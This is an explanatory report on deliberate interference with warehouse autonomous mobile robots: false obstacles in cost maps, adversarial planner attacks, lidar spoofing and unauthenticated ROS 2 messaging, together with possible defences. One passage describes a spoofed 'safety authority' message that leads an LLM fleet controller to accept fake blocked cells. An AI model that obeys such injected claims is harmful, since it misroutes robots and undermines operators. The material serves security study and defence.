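# Safety and security of autonomous mobile robots in warehouses against deliberate interference

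## How warehouse robots find their way, and who might interfere with them

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is a driverless vehicle that plans its own route and steers around obstacles. Warehouses use AMRs to carry shelves, bins and pallets between storage, workstations and loading docks. The older automated guided vehicle (AGV) does much the same work but follows fixed or centrally planned paths and usually waits when something blocks it.

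Some operators use both types. Amazon's Hercules and Titan robots lift whole shelving units in areas that only authorised specialists may enter, and navigate by codes stuck to the floor. Proteus, which Amazon describes as its first fully autonomous mobile robot, moves freely through a site and uses sensors to detect and avoid objects. The boundary between the types is blurry. Hercules takes its overall direction from central planning software, which makes it more like an AGV, but it also has a forward-facing 3D camera to distinguish people from shelves and other robots.

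Mobile robots are now common in warehouses. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted about 117,000 transport and logistics robots among the almost 250,000 professional service robots that manufacturers shipped in 2025. That category includes robots used outside warehouses, but IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*, which covers 2024, identifies indoor transport away from public traffic as its most important part. Amazon deployed its one-millionth robot in June 2025, according to the company announcement in Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025).

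AMRs are useful in a building full of people and forklifts because they can steer around obstacles. But this also gives anyone who can put an obstacle in front of a robot, or a false one into its data, some influence over where it goes and when it arrives.

### One transport job, from order to motors

Suppose a customer orders a kettle. The warehouse management system (WMS), the software that tracks stock and orders, looks up which shelf holds one. It then sends a request to move that shelf to a packing station to the fleet manager, the software that assigns jobs and controls traffic for all robots on a site.

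In *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics*, Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues (2025) write a robot's job as τ = [A, B, T_A, T_B], where A is the start, B is the destination, and T_A and T_B are the time windows for arriving at each. The fleet manager has to decide which robot takes each job and which corridors it uses. Making both decisions at once is practical only for a few robots and a map with a few dozen junctions, so larger sites split the problem or accept a good answer instead of the best one.

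The layers below the fleet manager differ mainly in how far ahead they plan. A schedule covers hours, while decisions such as overtaking a slow vehicle cover a few minutes at most. A route planner supplies the path across the floor, and local steering then plans the next few seconds of motion and converts them into speed commands for the motors. Planning is divided this way because conditions on a busy floor become uncertain very quickly, so a precise plan for the next half hour would be wasted effort.

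Robot systems differ in where these layers run. On many AMRs, the route planner and everything below it run on the robot itself. Brorsson and colleagues moved positioning and planning off the robots in a working Volvo truck factory, where six robots carry mufflers 150 metres to the assembly line up to 130 times a day. Fifteen ceiling cameras watch the floor, a local computer cluster works out positions and paths, and the robots receive their motion plans over Wi-Fi. Amazon's warehouses use a third arrangement. Amazon Robotics's *DeepFleet* (2025) represents the floor as a graph of marked locations joined by permitted moves. A central coordinator issues the tasks, and each robot can go forward, turn, load, unload or wait. These differences suggest that each design is exposed to different attacks. An attacker who wants to redirect a self-contained AMR would have to deceive its sensors or reach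 its onboard computer, while at the Volvo factory the cluster and the Wi-Fi link would be more rewarding targets.

The programs on a robot also need a way to pass data to one another. Many developers use the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software in which each program runs as a "node". According to *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), data flows between nodes within a single process, between processes and across physical networks. ROS 2, the current generation, adds security features that the first lacked. The ROS navigation project has given companies and researchers a reference framework, according to *The Marathon 2* (2020), so much of what follows describes ROS 2's navigation software. The software on commercial robots may differ, and manufacturers seldom publish how.

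### Where the robot is, and what surrounds it

Most AMRs rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. A sweeping beam produces an outline of the walls, racks and legs around the robot, though a flat scanner covers only one horizontal slice of the room.

An outline is of little use until the robot has an estimate of its position on its map, called its localisation. Counting wheel turns works over short distances, but the errors accumulate, and satellite positioning is generally unavailable indoors. Robots therefore usually compare the current scan with a stored map and find the position where the two fit best.

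The map has to be made first, but placing a wall on it requires the robot's position, and finding that position requires the map. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) solves both problems together. The software predicts the robot's new position from the movement of its wheels, corrects the prediction by aligning the new scan with the map so far, adds any new walls, and repeats. Brorsson and colleagues note that SLAM remains difficult where much of the scene moves, which is the case in a warehouse at peak hours. Reflectors, floor codes and radio beacons can help, but they have to be installed.

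The route planner uses a cost map, which is separate from this outline of walls. The cost map divides the floor into a grid and records how difficult each cell is to cross, or whether crossing it is impossible. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in the ROS 2 software, where a cell is typically five centimetres square and holds a number from 0 to 255. Higher numbers mean worse ground. The value 254 marks an obstacle and 255 marks unknown floor.

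Several layers write to this grid in turn. A static layer holds the walls and racks from the stored map. An obstacle layer adds live readings: for each lidar beam, the software draws a line from the sensor to the point of return, marks the cells along the line as free and marks the end cell as occupied. An inflation layer then spreads cost outwards from each obstacle so that routes keep their distance:

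cost = (C − 1) · e^(−ω(d − r))

Here C is the value for an obstacle, d is the distance to it, r is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline, and ω sets how fast the cost falls with distance. When ω is 3 per metre, the cost is about 56 at half a metre beyond the robot's radius and about 13 at one metre beyond it. A single small object therefore raises the cost of crossing a patch of floor much larger than itself.

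Two features of this design matter for security, although Macenski and colleagues discuss them as engineering choices. The obstacle layer treats lidar readings as certain, because lasers are accurate and this logic runs faster than the probabilistic methods researchers used in the 1980s. A single wrong reading can therefore mark a cell as occupied. The layer also draws every line on the grid from the robot's estimated position, so an error in localisation shifts all the live obstacles at once.

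A false obstacle is one that exists in the robot's data but not on the floor. How long it lasts depends on the layer that holds it. In the basic layer, the obstacle's cell clears when a later beam passes through it, but old obstacles sometimes linger in busy surroundings, which is partly why developers wrote a newer layer. There, obstacles outside the sensor's view expire, usually within 10 to 30 seconds. An attacker may therefore have to maintain a false obstacle, which requires longer access than creating it once.

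### How A* search picks a route

The route planner now has a start, a goal and a cost map. A common way to connect them is A* (pronounced "A star"), a method of searching a grid for a route. It works outwards from the start cell. For each cell at the edge of the explored area, it adds the cost of the best known route there to the straight-line distance to the goal. It explores the cell with the lowest total next, updates that cell's neighbours, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Because the straight-line distance never overstates the remaining cost, A* finds the lowest-cost route on the grid.

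Cheapest does not mean shortest. In the ROS 2 version, a step between neighbouring cells costs

d · (1 + w · c / c_max)

where d is the length of the step in cells, c the cost of the cell, c_max the highest possible cost, and w a weight that the operator sets. On empty floor the bracket equals 1 and only distance counts.

In a made-up example, a clear 20-metre aisle covers 400 cells and has a path cost of 400. Pallets along its edge then raise the cell cost on an 8-metre stretch, or 160 cells, to half the maximum. With w at 2, each of those cells adds 2 to the path cost instead of 1, which brings the aisle's total to 560. A clear 26-metre detour has a total of 520, so the planner chooses the detour even though nothing has blocked the aisle.

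When a new obstacle appears on the route, A* typically has to plan again from scratch. Macenski and colleagues timed their version on a desktop processor over 1,000 random journeys across a simulated floor of 10,000 square metres, a fifth of it occupied, and it took 89 milliseconds on average. Driving the new route can take much longer than planning it. In an open hall the detour may add only a metre, but in a long aisle between racks the robot may have to go back to the entrance and round. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, found this dependence on layout when they inserted false obstacles in a simulated warehouse and on a laboratory robot.

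A robot's response to an obstacle also depends on its local steering program. Some programs make the robot swerve around an obstacle that has appeared since the last plan. Others keep it exactly on the planned path, which suits approved corridors in industrial settings, and stop it until the obstacle moves or a new route arrives. A carton that would delay the first kind of robot by two seconds can therefore hold the second kind in place until somebody comes to look.

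### Why the safety stop stands apart

To keep a robot from running into a person, engineers rely on a safety-rated scanner rather than on anything described so far. The scanner is a certified laser sensor that stops the robot when something enters a protective zone, and it works independently of route planning. The robot also has an emergency stop, the red button that European law requires on most machines.

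Emergency braking is separate from route planning because a short chain from sensor to brake is far easier to test. Route planning depends on maps, wireless links and a large body of software that changes with every update, and nobody can show convincingly that all of it will work when a person steps out from behind a rack. The Volvo robots use different parts but keep the same separation. They carry no lidar or cameras and receive their paths from elsewhere, but each has a short-range radar and a bumper that trigger emergency braking on board. If the planning cluster sent a robot on a path through a pedestrian, the radar or bumper could still trigger the brake.

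But anyone who wants to halt work can also trigger the stop that protects people. The scanner is designed to react the same way to a leg, a trolley or a cardboard box, because missing a person is much worse than stopping for a box. The robot stays stopped for as long as someone keeps an object in its protective zone. Making the scanner less sensitive would reduce this nuisance, but it would also take away the protection for people.

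A stopped robot is also an obstacle to the others. *DeepFleet* describes how interactions among hundreds of robots cause congestion, deadlocks and waves of slow traffic, which delay jobs far from the original cause. Amazon Robotics measures congestion as the share of travel time that robots lose to one another: (t_total − t_free) / t_total, where t_total is the actual travel time and t_free is the time the same trips would take if the robots could pass through each other. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would otherwise take 80, the share lost is 20%. Amazon uses this figure to evaluate its prediction models, but an operator could plausibly also use it to detect interference if they have recorded the normal level for that hour and that part of the floor.

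### Accidents and intentions

Safety concerns harm from faults and accidents, and security concerns harm that someone intends. A carton that falls from a shelf into an aisle is a safety matter, but it becomes a security matter if someone puts it there to delay deliveries, even though the robot responds the same way in both cases.

Accidents and deliberate interference call for different reasoning. A safety engineer can ask how often cartons fall and how much harm each fall does. Past accident rates are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker chooses the aisle and the hour, can try again after a failure, and will favour the spot where one carton does the most damage. Szvoren and colleagues therefore begin with an attacker who wants to inflict financial harm, for instance by delaying or diverting a delivery robot so that a thief can reach it, or to damage the operator's reputation. They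 assume the attacker adds only one obstacle, to escape notice, and already has the map and the robot's start and goal, which they consider reasonable because robots work in the same building day after day.

A site also cannot treat safety and security separately. An attacker can exploit the protective stop, which is a safety device, and a security measure can harm people. For example, an emergency stop that required a password would be too slow to use in an emergency.

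### Four kinds of access and four outcomes

An attacker's options depend first on what they can reach. The four kinds of access below correspond to different points in the sequence from an order to the robot's motors.

| Kind of access | What the attacker needs | Where the interference enters |
|---|---|---|
| A person on the floor | Presence in the building | Real objects or bodies in front of the sensors; emergency stop buttons |
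| A device aimed at a sensor | Equipment and, usually, a line of sight to the robot | Sensor readings, before they reach localisation or the cost map |
| A foothold on the network | A connection to the site's systems, from inside or from a distance | Messages among the WMS, the fleet manager and the robots |
| Control of a robot or its supplier | Software on the robot, or influence over the supplier's updates or remote services | Anything the robot computes, does or reports |

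Someone interfering with a robot from the warehouse floor needs the least skill, and may well be an employee or contractor who is authorized to be there. Fenced robot areas, like those Amazon uses for Hercules, make this access harder, but AMRs that roam freely lack this protection. Aiming a device at a sensor requires no login, so the computer records an investigator would normally check may show only odd readings.

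An attacker with access to the network may be able to stop robots without touching them, because a robot that receives no orders sits idle. What security researchers fear most in a fleet is a compromised robot, one whose software follows an attacker's commands while the robot appears to work normally. An attacker can gain more by compromising a supplier than by compromising any single robot, since one update may reach many sites.

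Attackers can combine these kinds of access. A visitor who plugs a small computer into a wall socket starts as a person on the floor and gains a foothold on the network. It makes sense to classify an attack by the access that produces its effect. Different kinds of access can also produce the same effect. Szvoren and colleagues assume that their attacker alters the cost map either from a foothold on the network, by intercepting messages in transit, or from control of the robot, through malicious software.

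The four outcomes are delay, misdirection, stoppage and collision. A delayed robot finishes its job late. A misdirected robot travels to or through a place the attacker chose, perhaps a quiet corner where someone can take the goods. In a stoppage, a robot or a whole site stops working until a person or a recovery program intervenes. A collision is physical contact with a person, a rack or another vehicle. One outcome can lead to another, as when a delayed robot blocks a junction and the traffic behind it stops.

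The safety-rated scanner protects against only one of the four outcomes, collision, and it can do so by stopping the robot. It does nothing to keep a robot on time or in the right aisle, and delays and wrong turns are also the hardest outcomes to notice. A supervisor will come within minutes if the fleet stops, but a robot that arrives twenty seconds late seems to have been held up in traffic. Szvoren and colleagues chose to study delay partly because it is less likely to set off an alarm.

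## A false obstacle in the robot's map

In April 2025, Szvoren, Liu, Kanoulas and Tuptuk measured how much delay a single false obstacle can cause. Their robot plans its route with A*, which works correctly throughout but finds the optimal route on an incorrect map.

### Choosing the spot

The attacker already knows the map and the robot's journey, and must now choose where to put the one obstacle. In an open hall, the obstacle barely lengthens the route because the robot steers around it. If it blocks the only way through, the planner finds no route, the robot stops and somebody comes to look. Let L₀ be the length of the original route and L(o) the length of the best route once an obstacle stands at position o. The attacker looks for the position along the original route that makes L(o) − L₀ as large as possible while some route still exists.

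Szvoren and colleagues wrote software that finds this position by brute force, trying the candidates and keeping the worst. A warehouse operator could run the same calculation on its own floor plan to find the few metres of aisle most useful to an attacker, and watch those first, although the researchers did not try this.

### What the robots lost

In simulation, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, drove to 23 goals in a warehouse. A real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, walked through three small laboratory layouts: a tunnel, a turn and a T-shaped wall.

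| Setting | Mean delay | Mean delay as a share of the normal journey | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, warehouse | 17.78 s | 36.01% | 91.3% |
| Laboratory, tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% | 100% |
| Laboratory, turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% | 100% |
| Laboratory, T-wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% | 100% |
| Laboratory, all three layouts | 3.95 s | 32.49% | 100% |

The simulated success rate corresponds to 21 of the 23 goals. Dividing each delay by its percentage gives normal journey times of roughly 49 seconds in the simulated warehouse and 12 to 16 seconds in the laboratory. In the turn, an attack counted as successful delayed the robot by a quarter of a second on a journey of about 13 seconds. No customer would notice that delay, and an attacker seems to have little reason to cause it.

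Szvoren and colleagues write in their abstract that delays were even more pronounced in the real world than in simulation, but their figures support this only for the tunnel. The mean delay in the laboratory was lower than in simulation as a percentage, and less than a quarter as long in seconds. The tunnel accounts for about 85% of the total delay across the laboratory averages. Without it, the mean laboratory delay falls to 0.9 seconds, or 5.7%.

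Szvoren and colleagues also plotted journey time against distance. Longer trips took longer with and without the attack, but the line under attack was less steep, so the obstacle did not delay long trips more than short ones. They speculate that beyond some threshold, extra distance adds little difficulty. A simpler explanation may be that the length of a detour depends on the distance to the next gap in the racks, not on the length of the trip. If so, the percentages don't carry over to other sites, because a delay of 18 seconds is 36% of a 50-second trip but 6% of a five-minute one.

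### Why the aisle and the moment matter

A made-up aisle shows how layout and timing combine. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second has to get through an aisle 20 metres long. The only alternative is a route of 32 metres from the same starting point. If the robot learns of the false obstacle after driving x metres, and has to go back to the start, it loses

(D − L + 2x) / v

seconds, where L is the length of the aisle, D the length of the alternative and v the speed. A block that is in the map from the beginning costs 32 − 20 = 12 seconds. One that appears when the robot is 10 metres in costs 32 seconds, because it drives 10 metres in, 10 metres back and then the full 32 metres. At 18 metres the loss is 48 seconds, four times as much as at the start, from the same false obstacle in the same aisle.

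A false obstacle also differs from a real carton in its timing. The lidar would often detect a carton from the aisle entrance, when x is still zero, whereas an attacker who can write to the data may be able to choose x.

The delay also depends on the warehouse layout. If a cross-passage opens 2 metres behind the robot and leads to a detour no longer than before, the delay falls from 32 seconds to 16. Szvoren and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulated warehouse, where delays were large on the left side because the robot had little room to manoeuvre. However, cross-passages take up floor space that could hold racks, and few operators will give up storage to guard against an attack they have never seen.

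A false obstacle does not have to last long either. Suppose it appears when the robot is 10 metres into the aisle and vanishes 10 seconds later, just as the robot gets back to the entrance. The robot then drives the aisle again and arrives 20 seconds late. Waiting in place would have delayed it by only 10 seconds. A short pause before turning back would therefore reduce the delay from a brief attack, but would add some delay whenever the obstacle is real.

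All this assumes that the robot looks for another route. The robots that Brorsson and colleagues describe in the Volvo factory stop or slow down when something blocks their path, and never leave their assigned route. A false obstacle would presumably stop one of these robots, rather than delay it, for as long as the attacker could maintain the obstacle.

### How far the experiment reaches

Szvoren and colleagues assume the attacker already has either malicious software on the robot or a position on its data link. Someone with that much access might well be able to stop the robot or change its destination, but a false obstacle is attractive because the result looks like ordinary traffic. The study measures what an intruder can do without drawing attention. It does not address how the intruder got in, which may be harder in practice.

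The laboratory conditions were also easier than those in a warehouse. There was only one robot and no traffic, and an external tracking system supplied the robot's position, so it never had to work out where it was from its own scans. In a busy warehouse, traffic could make the attack more disruptive by filling the detour with other vehicles, or it could make the attack pointless because 18 seconds would fall within the normal variation. The experiment does not show which would happen. Szvoren and colleagues did not test any defence, and they did not use a commercial warehouse robot or a working site. They also point out that several small obstacles might delay a robot as much as one large one while attracting less attention, but they did not test this.

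The safety-rated scanner works independently of the cost map, so an obstacle that exists only in the map should neither trigger the emergency stop nor disable it, although the study did not examine this.

### Attacks on the planner's arithmetic

A* does its sums correctly and gets a bad answer because of bad data. An earlier attack made the sums themselves go wrong. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, looked at planners that begin with a rough path and improve it in small steps. Such a planner tries to minimise

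w_d · J_d(x) + w_c · J_c(x, a)

where x describes the path and a the positions of the obstacles. J_d is a penalty for undesirable motion such as jerks, J_c is a penalty for coming too close to things, and the two weights set the balance between them. The robot chooses x. But anybody who can move an obstacle controls part of a, and so has a hand in the very function that the planner is trying to minimise.

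A planner of this kind moves downhill on that function. If the function is shaped like a round bowl, the planner reaches the bottom quickly, but in a long, narrow valley it zigzags and may run out of time. The condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, measures how narrow the valley is. The adversary, a second moving robot, tries to move to positions that make this number large. It has no access to the planner's internal calculations, so it uses sharp swerves by the target robot as a sign that the planner is having difficulty.

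Vemprala and Kapoor tested this in simulation on two planners designed for drones. On a map crowded with obstacles, the target alone reached its goal in 84% to 100% of trials, depending on the planner and its settings. With the adversary present, it succeeded in only 10% to 53%. The target usually failed by hitting a fixed obstacle and seldom hit the adversary. When the second robot instead crossed the map in a random straight line, the target still succeeded in 90% of trials, so the adversary's choice of position caused most of the drop in success. The attacker needs a robot in the same space and knowledge of the map and the target's movements, but does not need a login.

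One suggested remedy is to use a planner that does not improve a path step by step. A*, for example, cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and it kept finding valid routes in tests by Szvoren and colleagues, but the robot still arrived late. Changing the planner can protect against a failed calculation but does not correct false input.

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search for errors that barely lower a standard perception score but still make a driving planner fail. This suggests that an alarm based on the map's overall accuracy could miss a single false obstacle placed where it disrupts the planner. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), which concerns robot arms, presents a method for placing a small number of obstacles using only the arm's published geometry and a view of the scene, without any access to the planner. If a similar method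 worked for mobile robots, keeping the choice of planner secret would help little.

### When a whole fleet believes the report

The laboratory robot had no other robots to delay. Bin Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, fed false obstacles to a simulated fleet of 3 to 12 robots in a warehouse of 48 by 28 cells. Each robot collects a load and delivers it. The robots reserve cells in a shared timetable, so changing one robot's route can force changes on robots whose own paths are clear.

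In Bin Khalid and Min's scenario, the false obstacle is introduced by a message to the large language model that operates the fleet. The message appears to come from a safety authority and says that certain cells are blocked. Bin Khalid and Min assume that the model accepts the message as true and ask what the fleet should do next. The attacker therefore needs a way to get a message to the model but does not have to touch any robot.

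The fleet can accept the report and drive around the cells, wait until robots have inspected them, or inspect selectively, as Bin Khalid and Min propose. In their scheme, robots first inspect the reported obstacles that lie on delivery routes, and leave the rest until the deliveries are finished or an unchecked obstacle blocks access to a job. Robots with clear paths continue. A robot whose path crosses cells reported as blocked can also continue if an inspector will get there first, and otherwise takes a provisional detour. As soon as any robot detects that a cell is free, the system removes the block and shortens the detours.

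They score each response by

1 − (extra distance with the response) / (extra distance if the fleet believes the report)

A score of 1 means no robot drove further than it would have without the false report. Zero means the response did no better than believing the report, and a negative score means it did worse.

Every reported score for inspecting everything first was below zero. With three robots and isolated false cells, sending as few inspectors as possible scored −3.89, meaning the robots drove almost five times as much extra distance as they would have if fooled. With nine robots, sending the whole fleet to inspect scored −17.18, or about 18 times as much extra distance. The score excludes time spent standing still, which would count against the method that halts every robot except the inspectors. The selective scheme scored between 0.60 and 1.00 in all cases but one. It scored −0.65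 with a fleet of three when false obstacles lay across every robot's route and one robot had to inspect them while the other two waited or rerouted.

When the fleet of 12 accepted the report and drove around the cells, passing robots still saw between 62% and 87% of them during their normal work. This is one of the smaller results, but it may be the most useful to an operator, because the fleet gathered much of the evidence that the obstacles were false without extra trips and did not use it.

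Immediate inspection did better when the false obstacles sealed off a delivery point, so that a fleet that believed the report could not finish. With six and nine robots, immediately sending the fewest inspectors was faster than the selective scheme, which waited until robots were free. It seems reasonable to inspect a reported obstacle immediately if it would stop a job, and later if it would only lengthen one.

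These results come from simulation under favorable conditions. Every reported obstacle was false, every robot was honest, and a robot within two cells and with a clear view always saw correctly. Bin Khalid and Min leave partly true reports for later work, but an operator would worry about those most.

*Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (2025) assigns each doubtful obstacle a probability of being real and a penalty for checking it. Suppose the map shows a block 10 metres into the 20-metre aisle, and the robot has to drive up to it to check whether it is real. Taking the detour at once adds 12 seconds. Checking first adds no time if the block is false and 32 seconds if it is real, or 32p seconds on average, where p is the probability that it is real. Checking is therefore faster on average when p is below 12/32, or 37.5%. If something else can check the block, the delay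 from checking falls further.

### Asking the robot's own sensors

None of the work described below tested a defence by attacking it in a working warehouse. The simplest defence would be to compare the cost map with the live scan. If the map shows an obstacle in a cell that a laser beam has just passed through, either the map or the scan is wrong. The basic obstacle layer already clears cells in this way, but an attacker with continuing access can write the obstacle back in. A separate check could detect when the same cell is repeatedly marked as occupied after being cleared. This check would have to run on a different computer from the map, because malicious software on the robot could switch off a check running on the same computer.

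*Adaptive Cost-Map-based Path Planning in Partially Unknown Environments with Movable Obstacles* (2025) describes software for a small wheeled robot that makes a related comparison for another purpose. It compares each scan with the stored map and enters anything that is not part of the known structure in the cost map as movable, with a reduced cost. The cost rises only if the robot slows down when it reaches the object, and becomes prohibitive if the robot stalls. A false obstacle cannot physically slow a robot, so one that entered through the scan would probably keep its low cost, and the robot would drive through it. Nobody has tested this as a defence, and it would be a poor rule near people, because they are not in the stored map either and would also be treated as movable.

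Any check against the scan also depends on the scan being correct. Attackers can falsify scans, and even an unaltered scan can mislead. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a roadside mirror makes a car's lidar report an object that is not there. In the paper's simulation, the car stops for this false object and the car behind runs into it.

A robot with two sensors can at least compare their readings. *Path Planning under Malicious Injections and Removals of Perceived Obstacles* (Banfi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a planner might handle a disagreement. If one of two equally trusted sensors reports an obstacle and the other does not, the obstacle is given a 50% chance of being real. The planner then looks for a path whose total collision risk stays below the operator's limit. In one simulated layout, exactly one of two obstacles is real, the first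 with a probability of 15% and the second with 85%. A planner that treated both as real might find no way to the goal. The paper's planner routes the robot through the less likely obstacle if the operator accepts a collision risk above 15%.

With a limit of 1%, which would be more sensible for a warehouse, the robot has to avoid anything that has more than a 1% chance of being real, so an attacker needs to create only a little doubt about whether an obstacle is false. Banfi and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is too slow for real-time use, since finding a path took between about 20 and 115 seconds on average. They proved that even a simple grid version of the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

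Comparing two sensors would not catch the attacker in the experiment by Szvoren and colleagues. That attacker alters the map after the sensors have taken their readings, so both would still show a clear aisle. It would be more useful to compare the sensor readings with the map.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization*, tried correcting the data instead of checking it. They trained a neural network to estimate an obstacle's true position from its previous position and velocity, and the robot plans with that estimate instead of the reported position. When the attacker added random errors to the positions, the correction raised the success rate from 68.3% to 95.5%. When the attacker replaced the positions, the rate rose from 52.2% to 96.3%. Standard filters for noisy measurements reached about 65% in both cases.

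Those gains are large, but they are against a different attack. Wu and colleagues protect the positions of real obstacles, many of them other robots, whose movements a network can learn. An invented carton has no true position for the network to recover. Wu and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot reach the robot's control software, whereas Szvoren and colleagues allow for malicious software on the robot itself.

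### Other robots and fixed cameras as witnesses

A second robot can view the disputed spot from another position. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes a scheme in which each road vehicle divides its surroundings into occupied, free and out of sight, and broadcasts the result. If one vehicle marks a patch as free and another marks it as occupied, one of them is faulty or deliberately sending false data, and the merged map shows the patch as unknown. The "out of sight" label is essential because, in a warehouse, a rack may block the view of a robot in the next aisle, and that robot's failure to see an obstacle is then not evidence that the spot is free.

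When two robots disagree, there is a problem, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which robot is wrong. Reports from more robots can settle the question, unless one attacker can pose as several robots. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) addresses this for drones that map a building together, by having each drone compare what the others send with what it can see for itself. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) assesses both the robots and the objects they report at the same time, by checking reports across the team. Neither paper is about warehouses, where long racks would often leave only one robot able to see the reported location.

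A ceiling camera can view an aisle that no other robot is using, and it does not run the robot's software. Covering a warehouse with cameras is feasible. *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 30 cameras over six aisles, each about 27 metres long. The system used the camera images to steer four robots that had no navigation sensors of their own. In 45 minutes, the robots completed 76 trips and covered 1.3 kilometres. People had to intervene four times, twice after collisions caused by a badly tuned controller and twice because the system misread a camera image. Only robots were in the test area.

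The experiment tested steering, and its figures overstate how well the cameras could check whether a reported obstacle is real. The system tracked the robots continuously, but the researchers had marked out the drivable floor only once, at installation, so a carton put down later would apparently not have registered. To save computing, the system also kept only 3.5 cameras active on average. A system that checked for obstacles would have to watch the aisle ahead of each robot as well as the robot itself, and recognise objects it had never seen before.

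At a Volvo factory, Brorsson and colleagues use ceiling cameras to map which parts of the floor are free or occupied, in cells five centimetres square, and refresh the map about ten times a second. A lidar-guided AMR could check its cost map against this one almost immediately. But the Volvo robots have no lidar, so nothing would contradict a false obstacle in the camera map. Where two cameras overlap, the software normally uses the closer one and ignores the other. Keeping the second view for comparison looks like an inexpensive improvement, although the cameras are not exactly synchronised, so a passing forklift could set off false alarms. Brorsson and colleagues did not test any attacks.

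Cameras are also independent only if an attacker cannot reach them by the same route as the robots. In that factory, the cluster that processes the images also directs the robots, and it runs on the ordinary factory network. A site that wants to use cameras to check its robots' reports would do better to put the cameras on a separate network, with separate passwords, and have the fleet manager compare the reports with the camera images.

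### Deciding when to delete

Deleting an obstacle from the map because no other sensor detects it could be dangerous. *Leveraging Distributed Sensing and Hyperdimensional Computing for Non-Line-of-Sight Passive Object Sensing* (2026) describes a simulation in which sensors elsewhere in the building detect a vehicle hidden behind a shelf and add it to the robot's cost map, so that the robot can plan around it early. The robot's lidar can't detect the hidden vehicle, so a rule that deleted obstacles the lidar didn't confirm would remove a real vehicle from the map just as the robot was approaching it.

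A safer rule is to clear a cell only when a trusted sensor has scanned it and found it empty. Bin Khalid and Min's scheme does this by keeping cells that no robot has scanned blocked for any robot that has to plan a new route. The type of sensor also matters, because a flat lidar's beam can pass under an overhanging load and the lidar then reports a free cell that the robot cannot pass through. In the example aisle, keeping a false obstacle wastes 12 or 32 seconds, while deleting a real one leaves the safety-rated scanner as the last protection against a collision.

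Some false obstacles will also outlast the attack. Live obstacles expire or clear, but walls and racks in the stored map remain until someone edits the file. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that corrupted maps and false landmarks can remain after the intruder has gone and spread to other robots through a shared map store. An operator who finds malicious software on one robot should therefore compare the stored map with a clean copy, or with the actual warehouse layout, before returning the fleet to service.

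## Falsified laser scans that make a robot lose its position

A falsified laser scan can corrupt a robot's estimate of its own position and so misplace every live obstacle in its cost map, whereas a false obstacle affects only one spot on the map. Researchers have produced position errors of several metres this way with research robots, test vehicles and road-vehicle lidars. None of the experiments below used a commercial warehouse robot or took place in a working warehouse.

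### How a scan becomes a position

Scan matching aligns each new laser scan with the map. The robot first estimates its position from its wheel movements, then corrects that estimate using the shift and rotation that best fit the scan to the map.

Schaefer, Lam and colleagues, in *LiDAR Spoofing for Compromising SLAM on ROS2*, write the quantity that the software minimises as

C = Σ r_kᵀ · W_k · r_k

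Each r_k is a mismatch, the difference between what the robot measured and what it would have measured if its estimated position were right. Some mismatches come from the lidar and others from the wheels. The weight W_k is large for precise measurements. When a mismatch is a single number, its term is the weight times the square of the mismatch. C is the sum of all the terms.

Take a made-up robot 10 metres into an aisle that ends in a wall at 20 metres. The wheels put it at 10 metres, and the lidar should measure 10 metres to the wall. An attacker shortens that reading by 2%, to 9.8 metres, which puts the robot at 10.2 metres. If the lidar has a weight of 9 and the wheels a weight of 1, the software looks for the position x that minimises

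9(x − 10.2)² + (x − 10)²

The estimate is 10.18 metres, which is 18 centimetres too far along the aisle. The false position also looks better than the true one, because its cost is 0.036, compared with 0.36 at the true position.

Errors in a laser scan have to be consistent to make a robot lose its position. If each of 400 beams aimed at a wall is wrong by about 2 centimetres at random, the errors largely cancel and the average is off by about a millimetre. If every beam reads 2 centimetres short, the average is 2 centimetres short, however many beams there are.

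The error also depends on the robot's surroundings. Suppose the robot can also see a wall behind it, at the start of the aisle, and the attacker shortens all distances by 2%. Halfway along the aisle, the wall ahead shifts the position estimate forward by 20 centimetres and the wall behind shifts it back by the same amount, so the errors cancel. At 5 metres in, the shifts are unequal, and the estimate is 10 centimetres off if both walls are weighted equally.

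The effect also depends on whether the map is fixed. A robot that matches its scans against a fixed map can often recover once the readings are correct again. A robot running SLAM updates its map as it moves, so if its position estimate is wrong, it records walls in the wrong places. It then matches later scans against those walls, so the error can grow and outlast the attack.

### Altering scans on the robot's network

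Schaefer and colleagues at George Mason University attacked a TurtleBot3 robot that ran ROS 2 and used a 2D lidar to build its map as it drove. Their attack, PULSER, requires a device on the robot's wireless network, but no login and no software on the robot. The device alters the distances in the robot's scans and passes the altered scans to the mapping program.

A robot can accept falsified scans because of how ROS 2 programs find each other. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how these programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. The Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard communication layer, carries the messages by default. It connects a sender to a receiver when their topic names and data types match, but it does not verify the sender's identity unless the operator turns on security.

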